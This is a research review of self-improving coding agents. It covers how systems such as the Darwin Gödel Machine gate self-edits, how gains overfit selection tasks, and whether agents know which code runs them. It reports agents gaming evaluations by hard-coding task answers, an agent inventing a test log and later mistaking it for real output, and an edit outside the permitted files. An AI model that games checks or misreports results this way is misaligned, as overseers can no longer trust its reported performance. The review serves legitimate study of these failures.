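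The first step of the search shows this effect most clearly, because all eight edits have the same parent and can be distinguished only by their text. The table compares the starting agent with two children, one from an arbitrary edit and one from the edit the predictor ranked highest. Each score is the average of 12 runs on tasks not used in the search.

| Model and benchmark | Starting agent | Arbitrary edit | Highest-ranked edit |
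|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, HumanEval+ | 82.3% | 81.7% | 83.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Polyglot | 57.4% | 57.4% | 60.1% |
| GPT-4o, HumanEval+ | 81.2% | 80.6% | 82.3% |
| GPT-4o, Polyglot | 22.0% | 22.2% | 25.2% |

An arbitrary edit barely changed the score on average, and Rong He found the same in the Darwin Gödel Machine's logs. The highest-ranked edit raised the score by one to three points. By the end of the search, the agents scored 0.1 to 2.7 points higher than those from Huxley-Gödel selection with the same number of tests, though some of these differences could be due to chance.

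Choosing a bad edit because of a wrong prediction wastes one round of tests (48 or 64 task attempts), and the resulting child joins the archive only if it ranks among the best four. Missing a good edit may do more harm, because the program never tests the edits it passes over. Training the predictor also takes many task attempts. The 96 practice edits used 6,144, about two thirds of the whole budget on Polyglot and a larger share on HumanEval+.

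### Recovering from an interruption

A gate does not help if the computer fails halfway through an update. In *Guardrailed Meta-Agent Loops*, Ma and Wu (2026) tested whether a self-adjusting system could resume where it had stopped after a crash caused by an outside interruption. The crashes described so far, by contrast, came from faulty self-edits.

The system works in a simulator in which a virtual robot learns to fold shirts. It uses no language model and cannot edit code freely. A table of rules selects changes from a fixed list, and ordinary code decides how much each change alters a few training settings. People set the goal, the budget and the evaluation, and the system cannot change them. It saves each completed step to a log and reads the log when it restarts.

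Ma and Wu interrupted the system at 24 points:

- before, just before saving and after each of the six stages of a round, which are planning, preparing data, training, evaluating, judging and choosing changes (18 points)
- at three moments during training
- at the start, just before saving and at the end of an idle period in which the system may also choose changes

The test was repeated with ten random seeds, for a total of 240 interruptions. Every run recovered and reached the same final result as an uninterrupted run, but 30 of them repeated a planning step because the interruption came after the planner answered and before the system saved the answer.

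Repeating the step was harmless here because the rule table always gives the same answer. A language model might propose a different self-edit the second time, as Ma and Wu point out for any planner whose answers vary. A self-editing agent could reduce the problem by saving the model's answer as soon as it arrives, before installing the edit. These results are evidence about careful record-keeping, but they provide little evidence about bad edits because the system could choose only from changes people had written.

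### Overfitting to the gate

A gate that repeatedly tests child agents on the same tasks starts to favour agents that do well on those tasks in particular, partly because of luck. Suppose 20 children can each solve 50% of all possible tasks, and each is tested on the same 60. The best score will be about 62% on average, although the child that gets it is no better than the rest. *RRSI* (2026) describes the same weakness in systems that choose the best candidate on the tasks that supplied the feedback, using scores that come from a limited number of runs and vary by chance.

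Harmful edits can also pass by chance. If a child's true success rate is 47% and its parent's is 50%, the child will still score at least as well on 60 tasks about 40% of the time, assuming their results are independent.

The other reason is that edits can copy details of the tasks. In a preliminary experiment, Xu let GPT-5.6 Sol attempt 120 GAIA2 tasks in total and varied how many it saw before each update:

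| Tasks per update | Updates | Score on training tasks | Score on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting scaffold | 0 | 31.7% | 44.0% |
| 12 | 10 | 55.0% | 47.0% |
| 24 | 5 | 48.3% | 54.0% |
| 60 | 2 | 40.0% | 48.0% |
| 120 | 1 | 40.0% | 43.0% |

With 12 tasks per update, the model wrote the text and answers of training tasks into its code. It gained 23 points on those tasks and only 3 on new ones. With 24 tasks per update, it learned more general lessons, such as how to format replies and tool calls, and gained 10 points on new tasks. Each result comes from a single run, so the best number of tasks per update is uncertain, but the copied tasks and answers clearly explain the gap between training and new tasks in the first case.

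Richer feedback can make copying easier. *VideoHarness-SRSI* (2026) compared editors of video-understanding scaffolds that received different amounts of information. The gap between the score used for selection and the score on new tasks was 2.0 points for editors that could not see the questions, 2.9 for those that could read records of the runs, and 3.2 for those with multimodal feedback. Human-written scaffolds showed no gap. As feedback became richer, the share of a selection lead that carried over to new tasks fell from 0.54 to 0.30, so a ten-point lead would shrink to about five points in the first case and three in the last.

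### How much of a gain carries over

Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, examined where the gains come from in three systems that automatically improve scaffolds. In most of their experiments, Claude Opus 4.8 edited the scaffold of another model. They divided each gain on the selection tasks into three parts:

gain = O + T + G

O is the part of the gain due to overfitting, measured as the drop in the improved scaffold's score when shortcuts such as stored answers are removed. T is what the starting scaffold would gain from the same amount of computation, for example by answering several times and taking a vote. G is the remainder, the most that could come from a generally better scaffold.

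Of 25 experiments, 21 produced a statistically significant gain. On average, overfitting accounted for 54% of the gain and extra computation for 14%. In one extreme case, on a benchmark of simulated household tasks, the scaffold grew from 66 to 503 lines and solved every selection task without calling its language model. The scaffold contained a table of where 47 kinds of objects are usually found.

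In five of the 21 experiments, the improved scaffold did worse than the starting one on new tasks. Two of these were on SWE-bench Verified, where Ding and colleagues had found no overfitting and assigned the whole gain to G. Their method catches only shortcuts an auditor can identify, and some of the remaining gain was probably luck. They also found that separate validation tasks were not enough to prevent overfitting.

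ELITE's comparison with the older systems suggests the same. The Darwin and Huxley Gödel Machines each gained more than 26 points on the SWE-bench Pro tasks that they used for selection. On SWE-bench Verified and Polyglot, the Darwin Gödel Machine's scores fell by only about one point and the Huxley Gödel Machine's rose by only about one point. ELITE, which had not used the tasks for selection, gained 25.6 points on SWE-bench Pro, 9.3 on SWE-bench Verified and 5.3 on Polyglot.

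Overfitting cannot explain all of this difference between benchmarks, because ELITE's gain was also much larger on SWE-bench Pro. The starting agent may have had a weakness that mattered most on that benchmark. But when a version of ELITE chose the best child by its score on 30 SWE-bench Pro tasks, the SWE-bench Pro result rose to 91.7% while the Polyglot result fell to 62.0%, two points below the starting agent's score.

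*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether changing an agent's scaffold is better than trying again with the same one. Each method got five attempts at each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, and the results were averaged over Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. Without access to test results, five rounds of scaffold changes ended at 67.4%, compared with 68.2% for one attempt with the starting scaffold. Making five attempts with the starting scaffold and letting the model choose among them reached 72.3%. GPT-5.4's score fell from 75.3% to 69.7% after the scaffold changes.

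With test results available, the successive scaffolds solved 79.0% of tasks at least once, while five attempts with the unchanged scaffold solved 82.0%. The improvements also carried over poorly to tasks that had not guided the changes. Scaffold editing did better on long games, where an agent must learn unfamiliar rules and gets frequent feedback. Under the same budget, it beat repeated refinement with a fixed scaffold by 80% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles.

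A gate can be worthwhile even when it doesn't raise the score. When Shah and Kathrotia let the editor rewrite the whole scaffold without their gate, the resulting scaffold solved 17 of the 40 test tasks, compared with 16 with the gate, but used almost ten times as much text per task. With a stronger base model, the gated scaffold solved 15 tasks and the ungated one 12.

### Whether stronger models broke their scaffolds less often

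The published counts cannot answer this, because each system defines a passing child differently.

| System | Editing model | What a child must do | Passed | Known regressions among those kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Attempt real tasks and edit code | 41 of 80 | Not counted |
| Xu | Four models from 2026 | Finish a run with a mock model | 34 of 35 | Luna's decline and Sol's last update |
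| Ren and colleagues, combined children | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Pass short tests of tools and main loop | 5 of 7 | 2 of 5 |
| Shah and Kathrotia | Gemini 4 Carbon, with a backup model | Do no worse on validation tasks, within a cost limit | 3 of 4 | Not counted |

Better models probably contributed to the rise from 41 of 80 to 34 of 35, but finishing a run with a mock model is also much easier than editing a real codebase. Xu's models could also run the check and correct their work before submitting it. Some of the children that passed that check might have failed the Darwin Gödel Machine's test.

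The comparison within Xu's experiment is fairer, because all four models started from the same scaffold and faced the same check. In each family, the stronger model gained more. The only failed session belonged to the weaker GLM model, but one failure is too few to estimate a crash rate. Luna, the weaker GPT model, never failed the check but still produced the worst agent. Xu's results suggest that stronger models make more useful edits, but they don't show whether stronger models break their scaffolds less often. Finding out would take many more attempts per model and a test of whether each child can still edit a real codebase.

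## Did the agents know which code was theirs?

GPT-5.6 Luna damaged its own scaffold even though Xu had told it, in the first sentence of its instructions, that the scaffold was running it. Other self-editing agents got much less information about whose code they were changing. No team compared agents that differed only in this information, so the evidence on whether it matters is indirect.

### What each agent was told

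| System | What the editor is told | What it can read | What it edits | What it cannot change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP) | Nothing about ownership; its source arrives as one more program to improve | Its own source and the scoring code | The text of a new version | The outer loop, the scoring code and the tasks |
| Gödel Agent | Its own name, class and module | Its code in the running program's memory | The running program | Only the base model's weights |
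| Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA) | To improve its own codebase | Its code and the archive of earlier results | A copy on disk | The program that runs the loop |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | A software issue and the location of the code | The whole codebase | A copy on disk | The program that picks parents and keeps the archive |
| Xu's system | That the scaffold "runs you", and which folder holds it | The scaffold, the program beneath it and all records of the last batch | Files that take effect in the next session | The program beneath the scaffold, and the checks |

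In STOP, Zelikman and colleagues passed the improver's source to the model in the same place as any other program. The source calls a language model, so GPT-4 might have guessed that this was the program that had just called it, but the method didn't depend on that guess.

Gödel Agent needs the names of parts of its own code because it patches itself in memory by name. Yin and colleagues open its goal prompt by telling the model that it is `self_evolving_agent`, an instance of the class `Agent` in the module `agent_module`, and that its task-solving function is `agent_module.solver`. If the model attached a new `solver` to some other module, Python would usually accept the change without an error, and the agent would go on using the old function.

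The agent also has an action that reads its current functions and classes from memory. Yin and colleagues call this "self-awareness", but in a footnote they limit the term to reading one's own code and files and exclude any philosophical sense. A program that opens its own source file would therefore meet their definition. They leave open whether an agent can become aware of its own existence or only improves its state as an outside observer would.

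The project notes for SICA, in the copy on Ecosyste.ms, describe a loop that runs the agent on its own codebase and then starts again with the updated code. To guard against one kind of confusion between versions, an overseer warns the agent if it tries to test an edited tool while still running the old one.

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the parent agent can work on its own code as if it were someone else's project. Zhang and colleagues write in the main text that the parent analyzes its own logs and proposes its next feature, but their appendix shows that o1 does both. They give o1 the complete code and a written summary that names the main file, the main class, the entry function, and the folders for tools and helper code. Their prompt refers to "the coding agent" in the third person, which is accurate because o1 is a different model.

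o1 has to write its proposal so that "a software engineer viewing the issue and the repository" can carry it out, so the parent has no need to know whose code it is changing. The Huxley-Gödel Machine grew out of the same code, so its agents probably got their tasks in a similar form. When Wang and colleagues write of agents that "edit their own codebases", they are describing the system from outside, and the editing model need not know it.

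Xu told the model the most about which code was its own. The prompt explains that the scaffold the model leaves behind will run the next batch of tasks and then the editing task again. It names one folder where edits count and another that the model may read but not change.

The question hardly arises in many related systems, because the editor runs on a different scaffold from the one it edits. Xu compared 12 earlier systems and found only four, including SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which the editor ran on the scaffold it was changing. In Self-Harness, another of the four, the model only writes a plan, and a separate program makes the edits.

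### Finding the code

Saying that an agent "knows its own code" could mean that it can find that code among other code, predict how an edit will change its behaviour, or notice afterwards that its behaviour has changed. An agent can have one of these abilities without the others. Luna, for example, knew where its scaffold was but misjudged what its edits had done.

None of the five systems tested whether an agent could find its own code, because the designers always gave the agent the code, a function that returns it, or its location. The systems' crash rates therefore don't measure this ability.

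The closest measurement concerns a smaller problem, finding the faulty part in a scaffold the editor already has. In *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, Rong He divided a playbook into seven modules, one general and one for each of six kinds of question. The same small model followed the playbook and edited it. When Qwen3-4B chose which module to change, its edits gained 2.7 points more on new questions than edits to a random module that did not match the failed question. With Phi-4-mini, another small model, choosing the module made no detectable difference.

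Knowing where to edit can help an agent more than knowing what went wrong. One playbook contained a planted rule that rounded arithmetic results to the nearest ten. Rong He showed the Qwen editor a failure from an unrelated kind of question. When the editor had to work on the arithmetic module, it still repaired 65% of the errors the rule caused on new questions, compared with 8% when it rewrote the whole playbook. In the experiment with the shop database, edits to the part that Rong He had identified as relevant gained 11.2 points, compared with 4.4 for whole rewrites.

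This advantage did not hold for Phi-4-mini, which did 2.5 points worse when it could change only one module. In all of these comparisons the editor already had the right scaffold, so they show the value of locating a fault but don't test whether an agent could pick out its own scaffold among several.

### Predicting what an edit will do

Whenever an agent edits its own code, it at least implicitly predicts what the edit will do, but the experiments scored only the resulting agent. A drop in the score could come from a wrong prediction, a bug in the code for a sound idea, or chance.

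Some systems also use one model to edit the code and another to run it, which makes it unclear whose behaviour the editor would have to predict. In Gödel Agent, GPT-4o writes the solver and GPT-3.5 runs it. In the Polyglot run of the Darwin Gödel Machine, Claude edits the scaffold and o3-mini uses it to solve the exercises. An editor that knew exactly how it would react to a new tool description could still be wrong about how the other model would react. STOP, the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench and Xu's system use the same model for both jobs, so they would be better for measuring self-prediction.

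Zhang and colleagues gave o1 some of their own predictions about the agent. They said it is very good at choosing the right tool on its own, so an edit should not force it to use one. They added that it would easily recognize common tools but might need explicit instructions for complicated ones. This advice came from people who had watched the agent work, and it may have helped the successful edits.

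Xu's system comes closest to recording the agent's own predictions. The model keeps a notebook where it can predict what an edit will improve and record whether earlier edits worked as expected. In its third update, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote that a model that rechecks its answer with its whole working history in view tends to repeat the same reasoning, so it changed the scaffold to clear the conversation before reviewing finished work, keeping only the task and the files. The prediction is plausible, but Xu did not test this change separately from the others.

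Sol also misjudged its own edits. It shortened long conversations by deleting old messages, which helped on long tasks. In the simulated bank, however, the deleted messages included the customer's requests, and Sol's first run scored below the starting scaffold.

Researchers could measure this ability with little compute by asking an agent to rank several proposed edits before testing them. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* already does this with a separate predictor, which ranked edits only slightly better than chance. Giving the same edits to the agent would show whether it can rank changes to its own scaffold better than a simple formula can.

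### Noticing that something has changed

A child agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine starts each task with no memory of having been edited, and it can solve problems without knowing that it has a parent. Gödel Agent keeps a history of its recent steps and can test its solver after a change, but its standing instructions provide no comparable test for its self-improvement code, where a bad edit can end the run.

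Xu's agents had the best chance to notice a change because they could read their notebook, the records of the latest tasks and, from the second update on, the record of the previous editing session. Sol used such records to build on its earlier changes. Luna noticed that its runs were getting longer but did not recognize its own deletions as the cause. Xu describes these cases in detail but does not report how often the models correctly identified the effects of their edits.

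Rong He's planted rules provide a small test of a related skill, tracing one's own behaviour to one's own instructions. Eighteen revisions began with a failure that a planted rule had caused, and the model never called the rule wrong in its explanations. When the failure came from a rule to write counts as words, the model often wrongly blamed the agent for disobeying the rule.

The revision instructions had asked the model to preserve the format of final answers, which might have protected the rule. Rong He repeated the test but let the model change any rule about how an answer is written. The model undid the rule's effect in 1 of 11 revisions, compared with 0 of 11 before. The model had only four billion parameters, so a current frontier model may well do better.

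### Better tools, a better fit or self-knowledge

The strongest candidate for evidence that it matters whether agents know which code is theirs comes from the Darwin Gödel Machine, where agents that edited themselves produced more working children than the fixed starting agent did. This result has at least three possible explanations.

- **Better tools.** A parent that can replace a single passage will edit any codebase more safely than one that has to rewrite whole files.
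- **A better fit.** The parent's tools may suit its own code in particular. For instance, it may have long files and also the tool for viewing parts of them.
- **Self-knowledge.** The parent may recognize that the code runs it, and so foresee problems or take more care.

The two versions of the system differ only in which agent modifies the parent p. In the main version, p modifies itself, and in the fixed-editor version, the starting agent g₀ modifies it. This substitution changes three things at once, namely the editor's tools, how well those tools fit the code, and whether the code is the editor's own.

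Several results suggest that self-knowledge was not the main reason. Agents in the version without an archive could also edit themselves, but that version produced no more working children than the fixed editor did, so editing one's own code was evidently not enough on its own.

The timing also suggests that ownership mattered little. If it had mattered much, the fixed editor should have fallen behind as soon as it began to edit its descendants. On SWE-bench, the two versions' scores diverged only in the second half of the run, when the self-editing agents had gained better tools. But with about 40 attempts in each half, chance could have hidden an early difference of up to about 20 points.

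The gap was much larger on Polyglot, the benchmark where Claude wrote the edits and o3-mini had to work with them. Claude's insight into its own reactions should have helped least there.

Rong He compares the higher survival of self-edited agents to the evolution of mutational robustness, in which biological lineages become more tolerant of mutations. By analogy, some agents' code may be harder to break. This could have contributed, but a run with a fixed editor also keeps only the children that survive. If selection for sturdier code were the only cause, the fixed editor's success rate should not have fallen by almost half.

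Researchers can't tell from the logs whether an agent's tools were better in general or just better suited to its own code, because each parent's tools and code changed together. They could test this by letting the best agent edit agents from other branches of the archive. If its tools are simply better, it should succeed there almost as often as on its own code, but if the fit matters, its success rate should drop.

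A test of self-knowledge would only need to vary what the agents are told about the code. Two groups of agents would each receive a copy of their own code, but one group would be told that it runs them and the other that it belongs to another agent. Tools and fit would be the same in both groups, so any reliable difference in how many working children they produced would come from what they were told.

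Such a test would need roughly 390 attempts per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60%. Running the ten-task check on all the children would cost about $45,500 on SWE-bench and about $650 on Polyglot at the prices Zhang and colleagues paid. Writing the edits would cost extra.

### Tests of self-recognition

The teams behind the five systems did not ask their agents to pick out their own source code, configuration or process from similar ones. Other researchers have built self-recognition tests, but for messages, bodies and models.

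*Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) examines whether models recognize their own earlier messages. Chat models receive conversations in which each message is labeled with a source, such as the user or the model. Without the label for its own messages, no model tested recognized them, and the paper puts the probability of this result by chance at 0.004.

A source file on disk has no such mark. The study did not test code, but if its finding extends to code, an agent could not recognize its own scaffold by reading it and would depend on a path or name from its designers. Even a correct mark does not always prevent confusion. The Darwin Gödel Machine agent that invented a test log had written the log in its own message, yet later mistook it for real output.

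*Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2026) adapts the mirror test for agents that can see. An agent in a simulated room has to find a mirror, work out the colour of its own body and walk to a cube of that colour. In other versions there is no mirror, or a text gives the agent a false colour. The version closest to the problem of recognising one's own code adds up to six other agents, some with the same colour, so the agent has to work out which reflection moves when it moves.

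An agent with several copies of its code could try something similar by adding a harmless line to one copy that prints an unusual word, then checking whether the word appears when it next uses the tool. This would work for Gödel Agent, which patches the running program. With an agent like SICA, an edit on disk has no effect until the new version starts, so the agent would see no change whichever copy it marked and might wrongly conclude that none of them was its own.

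*Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (2026) includes a prompt that asks an agent to question another agent and decide whether both are the same type of model. The agent may not ask about the other's identity or rely on its style, so it has to compare abilities. A perfect score on this test would not help an agent tell its parent from its child, since both run on the same base model.

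*Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (Yang, 2026) proposes a broader set of tests, which would compare what an agent reports about itself with facts verified from outside. Yang's definition of functional self-awareness includes identifying the running agent. In the proposed design, the agent's identity comes from a signed record that the agent can't write to, so a mistaken self-description could not replace it. The paper is a proposal and includes no implementation or results.

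The papers on the five systems also don't report any agent editing the wrong copy. In Xu's experiments, such a mistake would have been visible, because an editing session failed if it changed files outside the scaffold or left the scaffold's code unchanged. Only one session failed, and for a different reason. But these agents had the exact folder name and could run the check before submitting, so the result shows only that they could follow directions to their code.

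Ren and colleagues' first gate rejected one of 48 children for changing a file outside the permitted area. The change may have been deliberate, so the rejection is weak evidence of a mix-up. In systems without such checks, an edit in the wrong place might look like an edit that had no effect.

### Too complex to understand itself

Yin and colleagues worry that an agent may need "exponentially more intelligence to understand itself" as its code becomes more complex. An agent that could analyze and change all of its code at the start might lose that ability as it edits itself. They cite earlier work by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy for this possibility, and note that nobody has thoroughly explored where the limit lies.

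The Darwin Gödel Machine's logs show no sign of such a limit within 80 attempts. The share of self-edits on SWE-bench that left a working agent was higher in the second half of the run than in the first. The fixed editor's decline over the same period shows how code can become too complex for an editor that does not improve with it. For self-editing agents, better tools seem to have more than offset any added complexity, at least in runs of this length.

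The scaffolds in Xu's experiments were also small enough to read all at once. The longest had 1,086 lines after five updates, or about 11,000 tokens at roughly ten tokens a line. That is 4% of the 258,400-token limit for a single request given in Xu's printed prompt. The records of past runs are more likely to overload an agent, and they may have stalled SICA in Wang and colleagues' comparison.

Luna's mistake suggests that an agent can misunderstand itself well before its code becomes too long, since the scaffold it misjudged had at most 246 lines. The scaffold was hard to judge because the harm appeared far from its cause, in tasks where a deleted message made the agent search for the same information again. Line counts don't measure this kind of complexity. A better test would ask each new version what would happen if a particular part of its scaffold were changed, then make the change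 and track whether the answers become less accurate over the generations.
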